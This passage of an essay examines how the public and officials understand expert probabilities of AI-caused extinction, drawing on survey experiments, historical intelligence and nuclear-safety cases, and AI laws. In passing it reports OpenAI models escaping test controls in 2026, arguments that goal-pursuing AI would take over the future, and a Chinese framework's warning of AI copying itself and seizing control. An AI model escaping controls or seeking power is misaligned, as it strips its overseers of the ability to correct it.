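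Participants then rated statements about what AI might do. In February they rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem. That wording mixes up whether AI could do something with whether it will, as the headlines about Hubinger did. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this, and from May they also asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

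The extinction headlines raised concern about catastrophe slightly. On the five-point capability scale, ratings of existential risks rose by 0.28 in February and 0.25 in June, about a fifteenth of the scale's range. If the distraction hypothesis is right, the same headlines should have lowered ratings of present harms. The table shows how those ratings changed.

| Rating of present harms | Scale | Experiment | Change after extinction headlines | Significant after correction |
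|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | February | +0.18 | Yes |
| The same | 1–5 | June | +0.12 | No |
| The same | 1–10 | June | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood within ten years | 1–10 | May | +0.36 | No |
| The same | 1–10 | June | +0.07 | No |
| Impact if they happen | 1–10 | May | −0.42 | Just short |
| The same | 1–10 | June | +0.11 | No |

The correction is needed because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all 69 were false, three or four would probably pass the usual 5% significance test by chance.

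Only the fall in perceived impact in May fits the distraction hypothesis, and it did not recur in June, when the sample was larger. The other six changes go the opposite way. This is fairly good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about bias or job losses, at least during a short online survey.

Hoes and Gilardi write in the body of their paper that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction, but the paper's title is an unqualified claim that the warnings don't distract. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, also left out the qualification, reporting that Hoes had checked the claim that warnings distract and it "simply is not true".

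*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanize chatbots, describes the finding more carefully, as evidence against distraction in individuals. It leaves open whether warnings of extinction affect funding, regulators' attention or governments' choice of expert advisers. Critics whom the review cites, such as Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, focus mostly on those institutions. Results from individuals may not carry over to institutions, because a research funder with a fixed budget has to choose between concerns, while a survey participant can be very worried about all of them at once.

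Participants in the June experiment rated existential risks as less likely than present harms, but rated the impact of both, if they happened, about the same. If the horror of extinction had gripped them, as probability neglect predicts, they would presumably have rated its impact far above that of misinformation. The scale stopped at ten, so they may have had little room to rate extinction above the present harms. Still, the result fits the low priority that Coleman and colleagues' participants gave to extinction.

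### Earlier dates for job losses

Hinton's time horizon has shrunk from decades to perhaps ten years. Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University tested whether shorter timelines make the public more alarmed, using the less drastic forecast that AI will take people's jobs. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) gives their abstract, and the university's news article *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes the method.

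In March 2024 Menon and Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The first of these groups read that this kind of AI would arrive in 2026, the second 2030 and the third 2060. The fourth group read no forecast. All participants then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, said how worried they were, and rated policies such as retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income.

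Overall, people who read a forecast were somewhat more worried about unemployment than those who didn't. But earlier dates did not make people more worried than later ones, and no date changed their support for any of the policies. When each date was considered separately, only the group that read 2060 was significantly more worried. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found a distant date more believable. That is plausible, but their study did not test how credible people found the forecasts. I would not conclude that 2060 frightens people more than 2026, because with only about 600 people in each group, one date can pass a significance test while the others narrowly miss it.

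The news article also shows how easily a summary can change such a result. Its headline claims that people don't worry about losing jobs to AI, but the experiment measured how much a forecast changed their worry. People who were already worried could read another forecast and feel no different. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) reports that American workers at the end of 2025 put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20% on average. The news article also reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more worried, while Menon and Zhang's abstract reports that they generally did not.

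It is uncertain how far this transfers to extinction. Few people convert forecasts of any kind into a risk per year, so a shorter horizon for extinction may also go largely unnoticed. On the other hand, people can judge from experience whether a machine could do their jobs. Nobody has comparable experience of human extinction, so people might rely more on experts or ignore them altogether. Menon and Zhang also gave their participants dates rather than probabilities, and the experts in their texts weren't famous. Their study therefore provides some evidence about time horizons but very little about how people interpret a probability such as "10%".

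### Ten arguments and one about music

AI Impacts, which runs the surveys of AI researchers, has also tested arguments on the public. Katja Grace's *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the largest. Each participant estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, then read one argument and answered the question again.

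One argument in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* is that people will build highly competent AI systems that pursue goals by themselves, but will fail to give them goals compatible with human welfare, so the systems will end up controlling the future. AI Impacts added an eleventh text as a control. It was introduced like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to producing music.

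In the main poll, 20% of participants raised their estimate after reading, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The ten real arguments raised estimates by an average of 1.3 percentage points, a small change from a starting average of 24% and median of 11%. The music text raised estimates more often than two of the real arguments did, and participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. One participant rated an argument four out of five and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

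These results are a reason to distrust people's own reports of what persuades them. But Grace calls the work "small and scrappy" and says nobody checked it carefully for errors. Only about 45 people read each argument, so the ranking of the arguments could easily change in another sample.

An earlier AI Impacts poll had the opposite result. It listed counterarguments under each argument, and of 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate and only 7 raised it. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, the average change became positive. A reader suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, which might inform readers better without simply favoring whichever side's argument came last.

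The least effective argument was the one from expert opinion. According to another reader, the argument was that experts give extinction "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)". This is the closest any of these studies came to testing an expert's number. The reader offered a sensible explanation for why it failed. Half of the participants had already given 11% or more, and someone who starts at 20% has good reason to lower their estimate after learning that experts say 5%.

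If that explanation is right, the same published figure will alarm some people and reassure others, depending on what they believed before. The 5% median from the surveys of AI researchers would lower the estimates of many Americans who answer this kind of question, while Hubinger's "more than 10%" would hardly change them. AI Impacts didn't vary the expert figure, so nobody has tested this.

### Different answers from different answer boxes

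The answer format affected AI Impacts' participants more clearly than the arguments did. Participants typed a number, moved a slider or clicked a button for a range. Those with buttons gave substantially lower estimates, even before reading the arguments. The buttons included "under 1%" and "1–5%", and Grace agrees with her colleague Nathan Young that these choices probably made low answers seem more acceptable. Those with sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, perhaps only because it is hard to return a slider to exactly the same place.

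The effect was far larger in the Forecasting Research Institute's "1 in X" test, which casts doubt on the researchers' 5%. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained the test to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. His team first asked several hundred people, recruited online, for percentages, then showed them eight or ten known odds and asked again, this time for odds.

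| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds, after examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Taken literally, the odds mean that the typical participant thought humanity was 50 times less likely to die out this century than a person is to die by lightning, which was one of the examples, at 1 in 300,000. The same person might answer 5% to a pollster, even on the same day, so neither number looks like a settled belief.

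Karger suspects that many people who give a low percentage don't know the difference between 2% and one in 300,000. He recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI. When asked whether that meant a 0% chance of extinction, she said, in his paraphrase, that it was not zero but maybe 15%.

The examples may have caused errors too. When the team later removed the smallest odds from the list, several participants chose the smallest that remained. Their "1 in 30 million" may therefore have meant that they thought the risk was as unlikely as anything on the list. Karger acknowledged that choosing the smallest odds could be a mistake about probabilities or a way of saying that the risk is very low.

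The test also changed both the answer format and the examples, so it can't show which of them mattered. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* proposed testing them separately. One group would see the rare events as percentages, with lightning at 0.0003%. Another would see odds, but for common events such as rolling a five with a die. If the percentage group still gave tiny answers, the examples would be the cause, and if the odds group did, the format would be.

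When Karger gave the interview, his team had not yet tried the odds question on superforecasters or AI experts. When a different reader asked about these two groups, an employee of the institute thought the effect on them was probably smaller, because superforecasters are more used to probabilities and most of the experts had already thought about the subject. A smaller effect could still be large. If the question lowered the AI experts' answers by a factor of a thousand, their median for AI-caused extinction by 2100 would fall from 3% to 0.003%. Grace's reasons for believing that researchers don't mean one in a million by "5%" make a change of that size less likely, but the experiment would still be needed to test it.

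Odds can have the opposite effect on people who hear a probability rather than estimate one. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a research review, people generally find "1 in 20" more threatening than "5%", although the two are equal. The effects probably differ because "1 in 20" makes a listener picture one unlucky person, while someone filling in "1 in X" can make X as large as they like. Axios' "one-in-ten" comparison with an aircraft may therefore have sounded worse than Hubinger's own "10%". The review also warns against comparing odds with different second numbers, because some people take 1 in 700 to be a bigger risk than 1 in 500.

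### An hour at Harvard

A longer warning might have more effect than a headline or a paragraph. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke about the book at Harvard for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a physicist at the university, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

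About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, while the average rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more because Kestin and Soares had asked people to choose from seven ranges, and 50% and 70% are the midpoints of the ranges 40–60% and 60–80%. When the middle person moves from one range to the next, the median jumps by 20 points. Fifty-four of the 89 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

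Newcomers moved most.

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The one remaining person had never heard of the arguments. Two of the ten experts account for the whole fall in that row, so it is only weak evidence that experts react differently. Field's short reading passages also did not change AI experts' views much.

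Kestin and Soares had no control group, and they were themselves the evening's moderator and speaker. People who have just heard a speaker argue that AI will kill everyone may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. Forty people answered only the first survey, so the results would leave out anyone who left early because the talk bored or annoyed them. A second audience, hearing an equally long talk on some other danger, would have shown how much people's answers drift upward after any such evening. The music text served as a control in the AI Impacts polls, where it turned out to matter.

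The answer ranges may also explain part of the high starting point. AI Impacts offered separate choices for under 1% and 1–5%, and got low answers. On the Harvard question, the lowest choice was "Under 5%", labelled "very unlikely or impossible", and the middle choice was "roughly a coin flip". Someone who is unsure may well choose the middle. Respondents were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which would raise the estimates of people who expect governments to step in.

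Even so, the event seems to have had a real effect on people who knew little about the subject, despite Kestin's counterarguments. Counterarguments lowered estimates in AI Impacts' first poll, but at Harvard, Soares was there to answer them.

### What campaigners learned

Groups that want the public to act on AI run their own tests of which messages work. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people, in which extinction was the weakest theme and jobs and risks to children were the strongest. The team came from the Seismic Foundation, the communications agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, and the paper's stated purpose is to mobilize the public. The team argues that campaigns centred on existential risk haven't produced lasting public pressure, and recommends talking about harms closer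 to people's lives.

They offer three reasons why warnings of extinction have little effect. People avoid thinking about death. People also underestimate anything that grows by repeated doubling, as AI's abilities may. Finally, most people see no connection between extinction and their own lives. Jain and Yank-Jacobs gave much the same explanation for why so few voters who expect extinction base their vote on it.

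Campaigners look for messages that get people to sign, call or vote, and a message can fail at this even if people believe it. Someone might accept that AI could end humanity but see nothing to do about it. Trippenbach and colleagues' result is therefore better evidence about what mobilizes people than about the probability they have in mind. It is consistent, though, with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that participants were much more concerned about present harms, whichever headlines they had read.

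It also fits a result from the AI Impacts polls. The arguments that raised estimates most described familiar human problems getting out of control, such as people making destructive tools or events moving too fast to manage. Arguments about AI as a new species or a competitor with its own goals raised them less. Slovic's finding that people judge unfamiliar hazards to be riskier seems to predict the reverse. Perhaps unfamiliarity frightens people only after they accept that a hazard exists. Everyone in Slovic's studies already knew that nuclear power was real, whereas someone who reads about hostile superintelligence first has to decide whether to believe in it.

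### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to read either an expert's probability of AI catastrophe or the same warning in words. There is therefore no direct test of Gold's advice that researchers should warn people without giving numbers, or of the belief that giving a number makes people take a warning seriously.

Hubinger's post would suit such a test because he put the warning in one sentence and the number in the next. Some versions would need figures that Hubinger never gave, so the experimenter could attribute the text to an unnamed senior safety researcher.

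| Version | What the participant reads | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | The researcher earnestly believes AI could kill all humans within the next decade | The warning without a number |
| Words and number | The same, and personally thinks the chance is more than 10% | What the number adds |
| Other sizes | The same, with 1% or 50% in place of 10% | Whether people respond to the size of the number |
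| Odds | The same, with "one in ten" | Whether odds sound more alarming |
| Headline | "There is a more than 10% chance AI will kill all humans within a decade" | What is lost without "personally thinks" |
| No warning | An unrelated news item | The starting point |

Participants should first say what probability they think the researcher had in mind. None of the studies above included this question, and without it nobody can tell a listener who misunderstood the warning from one who understood it and disagreed. Participants should then give their own estimate, half of them as a percentage and half as odds, because a difference that appeared in only one format would more likely reflect the format than the warning. Questions about worry, trust in the researcher and government spending priorities would show whether a changed estimate changes anything else. A second survey a few weeks later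 would show whether the effect lasts.

The groups would have to be large. If people's estimates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, a guess that fits the wide spread of answers AI Impacts received, then by the usual rule of thumb an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d points between two groups requires about 16 × 25² / d² people in each. That is 400 people per group for a difference of 5 points. For 1.3 points, the amount the AI Impacts arguments moved people, it is about 5,900 per group, more than the total number of participants in Hoes and Gilardi's largest experiment. Asking each person for an estimate both before and after the warning would reduce the numbers needed, but people who have just given an estimate tend to stick to it.

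Studies of other hazards suggest several possible results. People who read 1% might be as worried as people who read 50%, which would be probability neglect. If people who read only words thought the researcher meant about 50%, Gold's advice would make the public overestimate what researchers believe, as the climate panel's readers did with "very unlikely". Gold's case would be stronger if people trusted "10%" as a measurement even when the text said it was a personal belief. The number might also calm readers whose own estimate is higher, since they would learn that a worried insider is less pessimistic than they are.

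## What lawmakers and officials do with the numbers

Officials who hear a probability of AI catastrophe may have to act on it, unlike the volunteers in these experiments. Nobody appears to have tested how lawmakers interpret a p(doom). But officials have dealt with uncertain expert estimates about invasions, hidden terrorists and nuclear reactors for decades, and in a few cases historians know both what the experts meant and what the officials understood.

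### "A fair chance"

Early in 1961 the CIA was planning to land about a thousand Cuban exiles in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro. President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether the plan would work, and they replied in a memorandum dated 3 February that it had "a fair chance of ultimate success".

David Gray, the officer who wrote this phrase, meant it as a warning. Fifteen years later he told the historian Peter Wyden that the Chiefs had put the odds of success at roughly three in ten, and that it still troubled him that he hadn't insisted on numbers. *War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019) describes how readers took the phrase. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, understood that the Chiefs thought the plan unlikely to work. David Shoup, who commanded the Marines, thought the plan "should have accomplished the mission". Supporters of the invasion quoted the phrase in their briefing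 papers, and Kennedy came to believe that the Chiefs had endorsed the plan. After the invasion failed that April, he wondered why nobody had warned him.

People still disagree about what the phrase means. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* describes a workshop held some 60 years later by the forecasting company Good Judgment, where participants' answers ranged from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%. Accounts of the intended figure also differ. The same article gives it as 25%, while Gray recalled "three in ten" long after the invasion had failed, and the memorandum contains no figure.

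The rest of the memorandum could have supported either Shoup's or McNamara's reading. The Chiefs called their view of the initial military phase "favorable", but they also called the supply arrangements "marginal at best" and wrote that ultimate success would depend on a popular uprising or substantial reinforcements. They were judging an earlier version of the plan, with a landing near the town of Trinidad, which the administration moved to the Bay of Pigs in March. Even someone who read "fair" exactly as Gray meant it would have had the odds of a different operation. People who repeat a p(doom) without saying what event it covers or what conditions it assumes run into the same problem.

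### Fifty-fifty

Fifty years later President Obama's advisers did use numbers. In the spring of 2011 intelligence analysts suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and Obama asked how likely this was. The leader of the CIA team said 95%. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said 60%. Most of the others said about 80%, and analysts whose job was to argue the sceptical case said 30% or 40%. Obama complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion". *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2013) reports that he concluded the odds were about fifty-fifty.

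The simple average of 95, 80, 60 and 40 is about 69, and including every adviser would probably raise it. Friedman told KUNC in *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014) that by settling on 50, the president had in effect given the most weight to the least credible estimates.

Friedman and Zeckhauser use two urns of marbles to explain how to combine such estimates. In one urn 40% of the marbles are red, in the other 80%, and you don't know which urn you are drawing from. Your chance of drawing a red marble is 60%, because you are equally likely to have either urn. If you act as though it were 50%, you are treating the less favorable urn as more likely, without any evidence. People often lean toward the worse case when they don't know the odds, a habit economists call ambiguity aversion.

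Kay, in *The Point Of Probabilities*, thinks Friedman and Zeckhauser misread the president. In Kay's view, Obama was deciding without knowing whether bin Laden was there, not assigning a probability of one half. Obama later complained that the probabilities had "disguised uncertainty". In a television interview after the raid he called it a 55/45 situation, which fits either reading, since people often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean "I don't know". If Kay is right, an official who hears widely scattered estimates may conclude that the experts don't know, rather than average the estimates.

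James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, later said that the percentages were "not particularly meaningful" because it was all subjective judgement anyway. Morell's 60% was subjective, as a p(doom) is. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept this but reply that the figure still accurately described what Morell believed. They also suggest telling decision-makers how far the estimate could move if new evidence came in. Suppose two analysts both say 60%, but one expects next week's photographs to push the figure to 90% or 20%, while the other expects to learn nothing more for months. A president has good reason to wait in the first case and little reason in the second. People who publish a p(doom) seldom say how much or how soon they expect new evidence to change it.

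Bin Laden was in the compound, but this doesn't show that 95% was the right estimate, because the outcome would also have been unsurprising at 60%.

### Testing officials with numbers and words

Intelligence agencies have mostly preferred words to numbers for expressing likelihood. In 2015 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone using percentages for this purpose. One worry is that a number makes a guess look like a measurement, which was also Gold's complaint about Hubinger's "10%". *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this concern with 407 national security officials, most of them American officers of about colonel's rank.

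The officials read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike or a plan to help local forces fight insurgents. Some were given the chances in words, such as that the hostages were "likely" to be at a location, and others were given them as numbers, such as 65%. They rated their support for the operation from one to seven. If numbers create false confidence, the officials given numbers should have supported the operation more strongly.

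| Sample | What they read | Change in support when the chances were in numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 208 officials at the National War College | All three operations | −0.10, not significant |
| 199 officials at Air University | The hostage rescue only, with middling odds | −0.81, significant |
| 1,458 Americans recruited online | All three operations | −0.45, significant |

Seeing numbers did not make any group more willing to act. It also made the Air University officials more supportive of waiting for further information, which they rated 4.11 with numbers and 3.14 without. Friedman and colleagues conclude that numbers make decision-makers more cautious, but the evidence for officials comes mostly from one scenario. In the War College sample, only one of nine comparisons was statistically significant, the hostage rescue with middling odds. The Air University officials read the same version,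 and the result held up. The drone strike and the aid plan had no clear effect among officials. One possible explanation for the caution is that readers took "likely" to mean more than 65%, so the number lowered their expectations.

This is hard to apply to AI. In the stories, one option was clearly the risky one. With AI, some officials think building the systems is the risky action, and others think it is holding back while a rival country builds them. A number that makes people cautious could strengthen either position.

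Numbers worked less well when the officials had to supply them. In a second experiment, they estimated the chances that statements such as "Russia's economy grew in 2014" were true. They were more overconfident when they gave percentages than when they chose from a list of phrases, and the difference was larger among those who were already bad at the task.

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, later gathered 63,130 such judgements from 1,894 officials at four military colleges, who came from more than forty NATO allies and partner countries. Statements they rated 90% likely were true 58% of the time. Ninety-six percent of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain about everything. They were especially prone to false positives, giving too high a chance to false statements. In this larger set, it made little difference whether they answered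 in numbers or words, which casts some doubt on the earlier finding. Two minutes of training noticeably reduced their overconfidence.

These were quick survey answers, given without the colleagues and checking that go into a real assessment. Still, they suggest that an official who turns an expert's estimate into a personal judgement will probably make it too definite. Replacing numbers with words can also make forecasts less accurate. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) rounded 888,328 forecasts about world politics to match the phrases that analysts commonly use, and the rounded forecasts were less accurate. Those forecasts could be checked because the events either happened or didn't within a short time, but a forecast of extinction can't be checked that way.

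### The reactor study and its summary

In 1975, American officials had a probability for nuclear reactor accidents that was far better founded than those for AI catastrophe, and it caused them a good deal of trouble. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated the industry, had published an estimate in 1957 that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. An unpublished update raised the worst case to perhaps 45,000. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how the commission, under pressure from Congress and opponents of nuclear power, decided that it needed a probability to set beside these death tolls. It hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate one.

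Rasmussen's team broke each possible accident into a chain of failures, such as a pump stopping or a valve sticking, took failure rates from operating records where there were any, and combined the rates. Growiec and Prettner do something similar with p(doom), but none of their steps has a failure record.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put a person's yearly chance of dying in a car accident at 1 in 4,000, by lightning at 1 in 2 million, and in an accident at any of 100 nuclear plants at 1 in 5 billion. One of the commissioners, James Ramey, had wanted a section that compared nuclear accidents with everyday risks, and this section became the study's Executive Summary. According to the summary, other kinds of accident were about 10,000 times more likely than reactor accidents to kill large numbers of people. Its charts also compared reactor accidents with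 natural disasters, and the comparison people remembered was with meteorite strikes.

Regulators had long assumed that a reactor had about a one-in-a-million chance of a meltdown each year, but the draft of Rasmussen's study put the chance at about 1 in 17,000, nearly sixty times as high. With 100 reactors running, that is about one meltdown every 170 years. The summary could still be reassuring because the study also found that most meltdowns would kill few people.

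Congressman Morris Udall was among those who distrusted the summary, and his letters led the regulator to appoint a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the study had understated the margins of error. They praised the method but were much more critical of the Executive Summary, by far the part most widely read by the public and policymakers, which played down both the uncertainty and the full consequences of an accident.

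In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the 1975 report's summary and said it did not regard the overall risk figure as reliable. It kept the method, which its staff could use to compare designs or look for the weakest points in a plant. They could not make the study's probabilities the main basis for a decision, or send out more copies of the study without the review attached. A few days later The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, a television programme, told viewers that the commission had withdrawn its endorsement of the 1975 report. Because the programme did not distinguish the summary from the rest, a viewer could easily have concluded that the whole study was worthless.

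Ten weeks after the commission's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Small leaks and human error both played a part in the accident. Rasmussen's team had found that these and other seemingly minor events contributed most to the danger, and Lewis and colleagues had already complained that the regulator wasn't giving these findings enough attention. So for four years officials had quoted the study's least reliable number and made too little use of its findings about the main sources of danger. After the accident, Wellock writes, the study regained its reputation, and regulators now treat it as the founding work of their method.

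### Extinction in the hearing room

US senators have heard warnings about AI and extinction since 2023, usually without a number. That May, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read aloud a sentence Altman had written years before, which called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Pressed later about his worst fears, Altman said that if the technology went wrong, it could "go quite wrong".

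Within seconds, a sentence about the end of humanity had become one about employment. A percentage might have made that harder. The word "probably" in Altman's sentence refers to whether AI is the greatest threat, not to whether the threat will come true.

Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei testified to the same subcommittee that July, mostly about timing. Bengio warned that human-level AI could be years away rather than many decades, and Amodei warned that within two or three years AI might be able to help people make biological weapons. Amodei's claim was more useful to legislators because someone can test whether a model gives that sort of help.

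In December 2023, senators reportedly asked participants in a closed forum on AI "doomsday scenarios" to state their p(doom). The forum was one of a series on AI held by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader. Because the session was private, there is no transcript to show what senators made of the answers. The policy roadmap that Schumer and three colleagues published in May 2024 contained no such probability. It recommended an approach to risk that focused on what AI systems can do, as measured by standard tests.

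Officials occasionally give their own estimates, of which Lina Khan's 15% is the best known. In June 2023 a television interviewer asked Matt Clifford, an adviser to the British prime minister, for the chance that AI would wipe out humanity, and he said it was "not zero".

### Ministers and committees

British politicians have spoken about the risk more often than most, usually without giving a probability. In an October 2023 speech, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, quoted a one-sentence statement signed by hundreds of AI experts that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He added that people needn't lose sleep over it and that some experts thought it would never happen, but that the consequences would be incredibly serious if it did. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had quoted the same sentence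 to the European Parliament the month before.

The sentence gives no estimate of the risk, which is probably one reason so many people could sign it. Someone who put the risk at 1% could sign beside someone who put it at 50%. It was also easy for a head of government to repeat, because there was no number for anyone to question. But Sunak's listeners had to guess what probability he meant by an unlikely risk.

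A House of Lords committee was more definite in its February 2024 report on large language models. It judged it "almost certain" that existential risks would not materialize within three years, and "highly likely" that they would not within the next decade. British intelligence analysts have an official scale on which "highly likely" means 80% to 90%. On that scale, the committee's wording leaves a 10% to 20% chance of an existential catastrophe within ten years, which is Hinton's estimate and close to Hubinger's. The committee surely meant a much smaller chance, since its wording sounds like a dismissal. Gray had the opposite experience in 1961, when readers took his warning as encouragement.

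### Official reports

The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Bengio, is the nearest thing to a joint official view. Governments commissioned it after a 2023 summit in Britain. The first full edition, published in January 2025, drew on about a hundred experts, including nominees from 30 countries. It described their field's disagreement over whether people might lose control of AI, but gave no probability. Some experts found the idea implausible, others expected it to happen, and a middle group thought it fairly unlikely but too serious to ignore.

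This is an honest description, but a minister can't tell from it how large each camp is or what its members mean by "likely." Bengio could hardly have included his own estimate of about 20% in a report written on behalf of governments and colleagues who disagreed with him.

According to Scribner's summary of the 2026 edition, today's systems aren't capable of causing humanity to lose control. Readers can check this claim about capabilities against what the systems do, which is an advantage over a p(doom), but it can go out of date quickly. The edition came out in February, and by July OpenAI's models had escaped their test controls. That escape was nowhere near a loss of control by humanity, but anyone relying on the February claim would have wanted to know about it.

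National risk registers do use numbers, which makes the lack of one for AI more noticeable. Britain's register sorts sudden emergencies into five bands of likelihood, from under 0.2% to over 25%, and places a pandemic in the 5–25% band. The 2023 edition listed AI among the "chronic" risks, long-running problems that the register does not score. That category is reasonable for misinformation or job losses, which have no single date, but it suits an AI takeover less well, since that would be an event, like a pandemic.

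The United States went further with the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which required the government to collect expert estimates of the likelihood and consequences of global catastrophes over the next 30 years, including separate estimates for particular threats where these were feasible and credible. RAND, a research organization that often works for the government, carried out the assessment and published it in 2024. It covered AI, asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Scientists can use craters and volcanic deposits to estimate how often large asteroid impacts and eruptions occur, but there is no comparable record for AI. RAND described how AI might make the other dangers worse but did not give the odds of an AI catastrophe.

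RAND researchers returned to the subject in 2025, asking more narrowly whether anyone could describe a scenario in which AI would conclusively be an extinction threat. They examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate overheating of the planet. They found that extinction would be extremely hard to bring about, even for an AI that was trying, but couldn't rule it out. They recommended watching for warning signs, such as AI systems gaining control of critical machinery. Much like the nuclear regulator's 1979 guidance to its staff, this approach uses the analysis to find weak points without relying on the overall probability.

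### Laws without odds

An estimate such as "more than 10%" is of little use to legislators, who need a rule that a company can follow and a court can apply. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but it doesn't require regulators to calculate that probability for the most powerful general models. It presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. This is a crude measure of danger, but a company can calculate it. The developer must then assess the dangers and report serious incidents.

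California's September 2025 law on advanced AI defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. "Foreseeable and material" expresses a probability in words, of the kind that courts are used to interpreting. Fifty deaths is also the threshold in the Forecasting Research Institute's question about serious harm. A Californian official and Hubinger can therefore both use the word "catastrophe" for events whose death tolls differ by a factor of more than a hundred million.

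Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill the year before, asking in his veto message for rules based on an empirical analysis of AI systems and their capabilities. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal took up a similar idea in September 2025, in a bill that would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems and collect data on how likely they are to cause harm, including through loss of control. Under their bill, the government would work out the probability itself, and the text, like the European and Californian ones, doesn't use an expert estimate.

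China's official guidance also gives no probabilities for the risks it lists. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a Chinese standards committee published in September 2024, warns of many risks, including that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to seize control from humans.

### Three uses

The uses that officials have found for the experts' odds fall into three groups, and the groups are far from equal in size.

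| What officials do with the odds | Example | What happens to the number |
|---|---|---|
| Quote them as a reason to act | Darren Jones, asking Britain's prime minister for a treaty, cites Hubinger's comments | It supports a request that Hubinger didn't make |
| Treat them as evidence that experts are guessing or can't agree | Clapper on the bin Laden estimates; Sunak, more mildly, on AI | The spread of opinion matters more than any estimate |
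| Leave them out | The international report, Britain's risk register, the laws in Europe and California | Words, computing power or the size of the harm take its place |

These examples are too few to show how often each use occurs, and speeches in parliaments around the world surely contain more of the first. But the third dominates in formal documents. The second is easier to find among people outside government, such as Jensen Huang, than among officials, who tend to describe disagreement politely and move on. Officials dealing with AI mostly choose to use phrases even though they have plenty of estimates, unlike the officials in Kennedy's case, who wanted an estimate and were given a phrase.

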